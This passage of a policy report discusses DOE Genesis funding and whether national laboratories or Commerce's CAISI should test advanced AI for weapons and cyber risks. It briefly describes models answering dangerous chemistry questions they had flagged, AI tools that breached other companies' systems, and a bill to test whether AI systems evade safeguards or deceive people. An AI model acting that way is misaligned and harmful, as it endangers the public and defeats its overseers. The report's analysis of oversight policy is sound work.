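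Wright told senators in April that the cut was just money moved to a separate AI and quantum category, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright to discuss DOE budget with House Science, Space and Technology committee* (2026). If DOE moved existing AI and quantum projects to the new office along with the money, researchers would keep their grants and report to that office, but they would lose the grants if the office spent the money on computers instead.

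Accounts differ on where the $1.2 billion would come from. The briefing paper agrees with Wright that the administration reallocated it from the Office of Science. But Hill Heat's *Budget Hearing* (2026), a summary for an April hearing of House appropriators, lists $1.2 billion redirected from the 2021 infrastructure law for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. These may be separate sums. If they are the same, Wright's explanation is wrong, because infrastructure money would pay for the AI and the Office of Science would lose $1.11 billion outright. The briefing paper seems more reliable on the request, since its total for all of Gil's offices adds up only if the $1.2 billion is included. Even so, the money could have come from the infrastructure law originally.

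House appropriators rejected the shift. The bill the Appropriations Committee approved on May 20 would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, 3% more than in 2026, and reverse most of the proposed cuts. It would not fund the new AI and quantum office. Without a budget line for that office, DOE would probably have to pay for more of Genesis out of the research programs, which could make Foster's complaint more pressing.

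The final figure is not yet settled. House leaders scheduled action on the bill in late June, according to *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills* (Picon, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its version on November 12. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11. Negotiators had not settled the amounts or the language meant to stop agencies from redirecting research money, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that wants stronger limits.

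### Who checks DOE's choices

Foster's complaint about the merger of DOE's six scientific advisory committees is partly about expertise. He asked Wright how DOE, without a committee of fusion scientists, would divide its money between two approaches to fusion, one that compresses fuel (usually with lasers) and one that confines it with magnets. The single remaining committee has a role in Genesis. In March 2026, Gil sent its chair, the physicist Persis Drell, a formal request concerning the mission (Gil, 2026, *Charge to SCAC Genesis Mission*). One broad committee may suit a program that spans many fields, but it is less suited to Foster's fusion question. Gil also runs Genesis while deciding what to ask the committee.

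DOE's choice of companies raises a similar problem. Oak Ridge is developing a supercomputer called Discovery with AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and Argonne is developing Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle. Gil presented such partnerships as a way to bring machines online in record time, but he did not explain in his written testimony how DOE had chosen the partners. Foster and April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, urged him not to rely on a select group of companies. Gil agreed, but that does not oblige DOE to hold an open competition. The committee would need the contracts and award records to judge whether DOE had favored any company.

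Gil was more specific about data. Companies and agencies may hesitate to contribute confidential data if a model trained on it could reveal it to others. Gil said DOE would treat each model like its training data. It might share models trained only on public scientific data, but would not release models containing classified information to private companies. Genesis would also use many specialized models instead of one general model, which limits how far sensitive information can spread. Treating models like their training data is a sound principle, but DOE would be enforcing it on itself.

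Democrats now want Congress to set tighter rules on how agencies spend money. Lofgren said she was considering language "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). She accused agencies of withholding money to move it to "their own pet projects". Ross said in an interview that summer that Congress would have to give the administration "much less discretion". Their remarks covered science agencies in general. For Genesis, such a law could set a minimum funding level for each research program or require DOE to notify Congress before it moved money to AI.

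AI methods change quickly, and under tight rules DOE might have to wait for Congress before it could shift money away from a method that failed or toward a much better one. A notice requirement would interfere less than fixed minimums and would still give members the information they could not get from Kratsios in July.

Getting DOE to comply is another difficulty. The Government Accountability Office faulted DOE's 2025 figures, in which the department had shifted money from wind and solar to water and geothermal. Lofgren warned Wright in June that his staff could face civil and criminal penalties for overspending. A new law would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

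## Who should test advanced AI: the national laboratories or the Commerce Department

DOE is building advanced AI through the Genesis Mission. Its laboratories could also test AI models, including commercial ones, to find out whether they would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The Commerce Department already has a small center for this at NIST. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The main House bill on the center predates that name.

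The Science Committee oversees the Commerce Department's NIST but not the weapons laboratories, where most of the nuclear expertise is. In June 2026 the committee approved a bill that favors Commerce, and a month later two other House members proposed a program at NNSA to test AI for nuclear risks.

### What a test requires

Testers often try to measure "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. In the simplest test, experts ask a model questions and grade its answers. Secrecy complicates every step when the subject is nuclear weapons. An expert can't tell whether a design detail is right without knowing the classified answer, and even the questions could show an outsider which details matter. A correct answer from the model may itself be secret. The test therefore has to run on a computer approved for classified work, and company employees without clearances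 can't see exactly what their model got right.

The weapons laboratories already have the knowledge, the cleared staff and the computers, while Commerce would have to borrow them or spend years building its own. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and a sponsor of the NNSA proposal, made this argument in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), saying the country already had "the world's leading nuclear security experts" at its laboratories.

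The argument is weaker for biology and chemistry, where much of the relevant knowledge is published and many universities and companies have experts in it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but still answered it. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

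DualChem suggests that CAISI can get useful results by working with a company. But a written test mainly measures what a model knows, and a novice with a correct answer may still be unable to make the substance. Testing whether novices can make it would take laboratory work with human participants, which DOE is better equipped to do than CAISI, a small center within NIST.

To test an AI model's hacking abilities, testers need a realistic network for it to attack. The laboratories have some unusual equipment for this. Livermore's Skyfall laboratory connects a simulated electric grid to real grid hardware, so researchers can see how the hardware responds to an attack. But the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) specialize in cybersecurity, and Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*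 (White House, 2026), gave them and the Treasury the lead in designing classified tests of these abilities. They must consult NIST, but the order does not mention DOE.

Companies that join the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration finalized the tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A month later, the framework was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The choice between DOE and Commerce is mostly about nuclear, chemical and biological risks, since neither department leads the government's main program of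 cyber tests.

### The case for Commerce

NIST's specialty is measurement. If two laboratories test the same model in different ways, nobody can tell whether a difference in their scores comes from the model or the method. NIST can write a common method that companies and other agencies also use. NIST says its draft guide to measuring uplift is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. In July 2026 it also opened a platform that grades models on data they should not have seen before (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

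The administration has made CAISI the AI companies' main government contact for testing, and CAISI can sign voluntary agreements with them, according to SSTI, an organization that follows science and technology policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised in 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Companies may share more with an office that cannot punish them. However, they can refuse to take part, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

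Another argument for Commerce is that a department building AI should not also judge it. DOE is training its own models under Genesis, and the laboratories buy computers from AI chipmakers and use commercial models in their research. A laboratory director might hesitate to publish a damaging report about a company whose product the laboratory's scientists rely on. DOE would also have an interest in passing its own models.

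Commerce has conflicts of interest too, because it promotes American exports. CAISI's instructions include defending US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a new AI laboratory at Commerce partly to advance exports. NIST also joined the Genesis Mission in August, with projects on manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST 2026). NIST has much less at stake in Genesis than DOE does, so concern about conflicts of interest still favors Commerce, though only modestly. The testers' ability to publish a bad result without permission from the officials who promote the technology may matter more than the choice of department.

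CAISI's independence within Commerce is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials. They would answer to Michael Kratsios and to the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited months earlier to help manage CAISI.

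The two departments could share the work. CAISI was instructed in 2025 to work with DOE, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to develop test methods and conduct evaluations. CAISI could sign the agreement with a company and set the test method, and a weapons laboratory could run the classified part. This would address most of the arguments on both sides, as long as one office was clearly responsible for the final assessment.

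### What the laboratory directors told members

On February 12, 2025, the Energy Subcommittee had a good opportunity to ask about AI testing when four laboratory directors testified: John Wagner of Idaho, Thom Mason of Los Alamos, Paul Kearns of Argonne and Kimberly Budil of Livermore. The transcript is the House Science Committee's *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs* (2025).

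Mason, who had the most to say about AI, told members that Los Alamos was using it to improve weapons simulations and cybersecurity, but that the work was "not operating at the necessary scale". He called for a national AI initiative and for classified "AI testbeds" at the laboratories to assess new technologies. He reasoned that AI often advances in the open, where governments can't easily control it, and that a rival might surprise the United States. Such testbeds could also check American models for danger, though Mason did not propose this.

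The other directors talked mainly about what AI could do for science. Kearns said that X-ray facilities at four laboratories had identified a third of the 180,000 protein structures that Nobel Prize winners had used to train their AI models. Budil said that Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer had 44,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculations, which made it ideal for AI research. Wagner mentioned AI only briefly.

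Mason also said that Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and had used an open model from Meta. It had recently agreed with OpenAI to install the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on Venado, a computer built with Nvidia. Venado would run the model in a classified environment for all three weapons laboratories. A laboratory with the weights on its own machine can ask the model secret questions without sending them to the company. Mason presented this as a way to use OpenAI's model for national security work, but a tester would need much the same arrangement.

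A laboratory that holds a company's model weights also has to protect them from theft. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, asked how many Chinese citizens worked at or visited each laboratory. Wagner said about 50 at Idaho, and Budil said just under 60 at Livermore, not counting permanent US residents. Mason said that about 100 of the roughly 18,000 people at Los Alamos came from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Kearns said Argonne had about 700 foreign nationals among nearly 4,000 employees, including a few hundred from China. These figures cover slightly different groups, but Argonne, which does mostly open research, had far more foreign scientists than the others.

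All four said they knew of no confirmed espionage by the people Harrigan asked about. Mason acknowledged past cases at Los Alamos, going back to Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union in the 1940s. He and Budil said that their laboratories give foreign nationals no access to classified information. Kearns said his laboratory vets visitors and reviews partnerships with foreign companies. These answers are reassuring about classified tests at the weapons laboratories, but less so about unclassified tests at an open laboratory, where a company's model might still be worth stealing.

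Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, asked what the directors would do if the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted access to their systems without meeting security requirements. Mason said the security rules are part of each laboratory's contract with DOE, and the laboratories must follow them unless the department removes or waives them. A company that entrusts its model to a laboratory is therefore also trusting DOE to keep those rules in place.

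### What the laboratories test now

No member asked the directors whether their laboratories tested AI models for danger, although some of this testing had already begun. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a project to evaluate how AI models could help people with biology experiments. In August 2025, Anthropic said that NNSA had been assessing its models for nuclear risks since 2024. Anthropic, NNSA and the laboratories had also developed a classifier that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. It was 96% accurate in early tests.

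Anthropic's figure describes a safeguard. It doesn't show how much the company's models could help someone design a weapon. The details of that are probably classified, but Congress could still learn which models NNSA has tested, how often it tests them, and what happens when a model does badly.

The Science Committee does not appear to have examined this work in public, perhaps partly because another committee oversees NNSA. Still, Mason told members about classified testbeds and OpenAI's model weights, and they asked him mostly about reactor fuel, electricity and staffing. A member could have asked whether Los Alamos checked OpenAI's model for dangerous nuclear knowledge before using it.

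### The bills compared

Members of Congress have proposed several arrangements since 2024:

| Bill | Who tests | What they test for | Compulsory? | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4664 (2024) | DOE, as part of FASST | Dangers of advanced AI | No, a research program | Part of $2.4 billion a year, as introduced |
| S. 2938 (2025) | DOE | Risks of the most powerful models | Yes, before release | Not part of its main dispute |
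| H.R. 9363 (2026) | CAISI | Risks to national or economic security | No | $20 million a year |
| H.R. 9965 (2026) | NNSA and the laboratories | Nuclear risks | Large developers must give access | No figure in the sponsors' announcement |

The other 2024 bill, H.R. 9671, included classified computing, which testers need, but no office to run tests. Neither 2024 bill became law.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the strictest proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. Developers would have to submit models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to DOE before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The DOE program would also give Congress evidence for deciding on long-term AI oversight,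 according to a Congress Docket summary.

Compulsory testing would solve the problem of companies that refuse to be tested. But a threshold based on computing power could miss a smaller model that is dangerous in one field, and DOE would need enough staff to avoid long delays. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, rather than to the energy committee that had approved FASST. The bill has not moved beyond introduction.

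### The committee chooses Commerce

Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 18, 2026. Brian Babin was among the original sponsors (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The bill would establish CAISI in law, so that a commerce secretary could not simply close it, and would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The House Science Committee took up its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), under which the center would sign voluntary agreements with developers and run classified or unclassified evaluations of their models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center could also assess models from China and other adversaries. It could not issue or enforce regulations, and no government could use the information a company provided to regulate that company's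 related activities.

DOE's guaranteed role is small. The center's director would have to consult officials including the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security. DOE would get no money, no veto and no test of its own to run. It isn't among the agencies that must help decide which AI systems the law covers, though the director could invite it. Nothing in the text would stop the center from asking a weapons laboratory to run a classified test. The Commerce Department would have to report on its consultations to the Science Committee every year, so members could regularly ask about DOE's part.

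CAISI will probably rely on the laboratories to some extent because its funding is limited. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, although the law would expire five years after enactment. It would also let the center hire up to 15 technical experts at higher pay than normal federal rules allow. That could support a small, capable team, but hardly a separate classified laboratory for nuclear-related AI tests.

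At the markup on June 25, Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on experts. Babin supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's later progress. Zoe Lofgren withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the reimbursement of loans.

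Members adopted an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, by voice vote. It would have the center assess trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development", according to the House Science Committee. If AI systems can do much of the work of designing better AI, their abilities could improve faster than testers can evaluate them. DOE also has an interest here because Argonne leads a Genesis project to build self-improving models for science. Members also adopted an amendment from Bill Foster on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

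The committee then approved the bill 29 to 0. The vote shows broad support for keeping CAISI, but members did not have to choose between CAISI and the laboratories because no competing DOE bill was before them. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since the vote. In February, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and three colleagues from both parties had introduced S. 3952, a related bill on AI standards and evaluation tools (U.S. Congress, 2026).

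### A nuclear program at NNSA

Maloy and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9965, the ATOMIC Act, on July 27. The bill would have DOE's laboratories test whether advanced AI systems reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade their safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. It would cover only developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Those developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and DOE would protect their trade secrets. The program would last seven years, and DOE would report to Congress after a year and then annually.

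The spending threshold would exempt small companies and universities, but it is a rough measure of danger, because a company below it could still adapt a powerful open model for nuclear work. The main advantage over H.R. 9363 is that the largest developers could not decline testing. The narrower scope also fits the laboratories' strength. The two bills could work together if CAISI handled all the non-nuclear testing.

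ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the bill went to the Science Committee, even though Armed Services normally oversees NNSA. The referral gives Science members an unusual chance to question the agency about AI testing. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction.

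NNSA would also have to reconcile the program with limits Congress has already placed on its AI research. According to AGORA's summary of the law, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, outside organizations may use NNSA's resources for a lasting national security AI program only if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with NNSA's nuclear work. If that rule applies to CAISI, the center would have to pay for each test at a weapons laboratory from its small budget.

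Obernolte later backed independent audits as well. In July he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would require them for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Outside auditors could check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but without clearances and classified computers they would still need the government for the nuclear tests.
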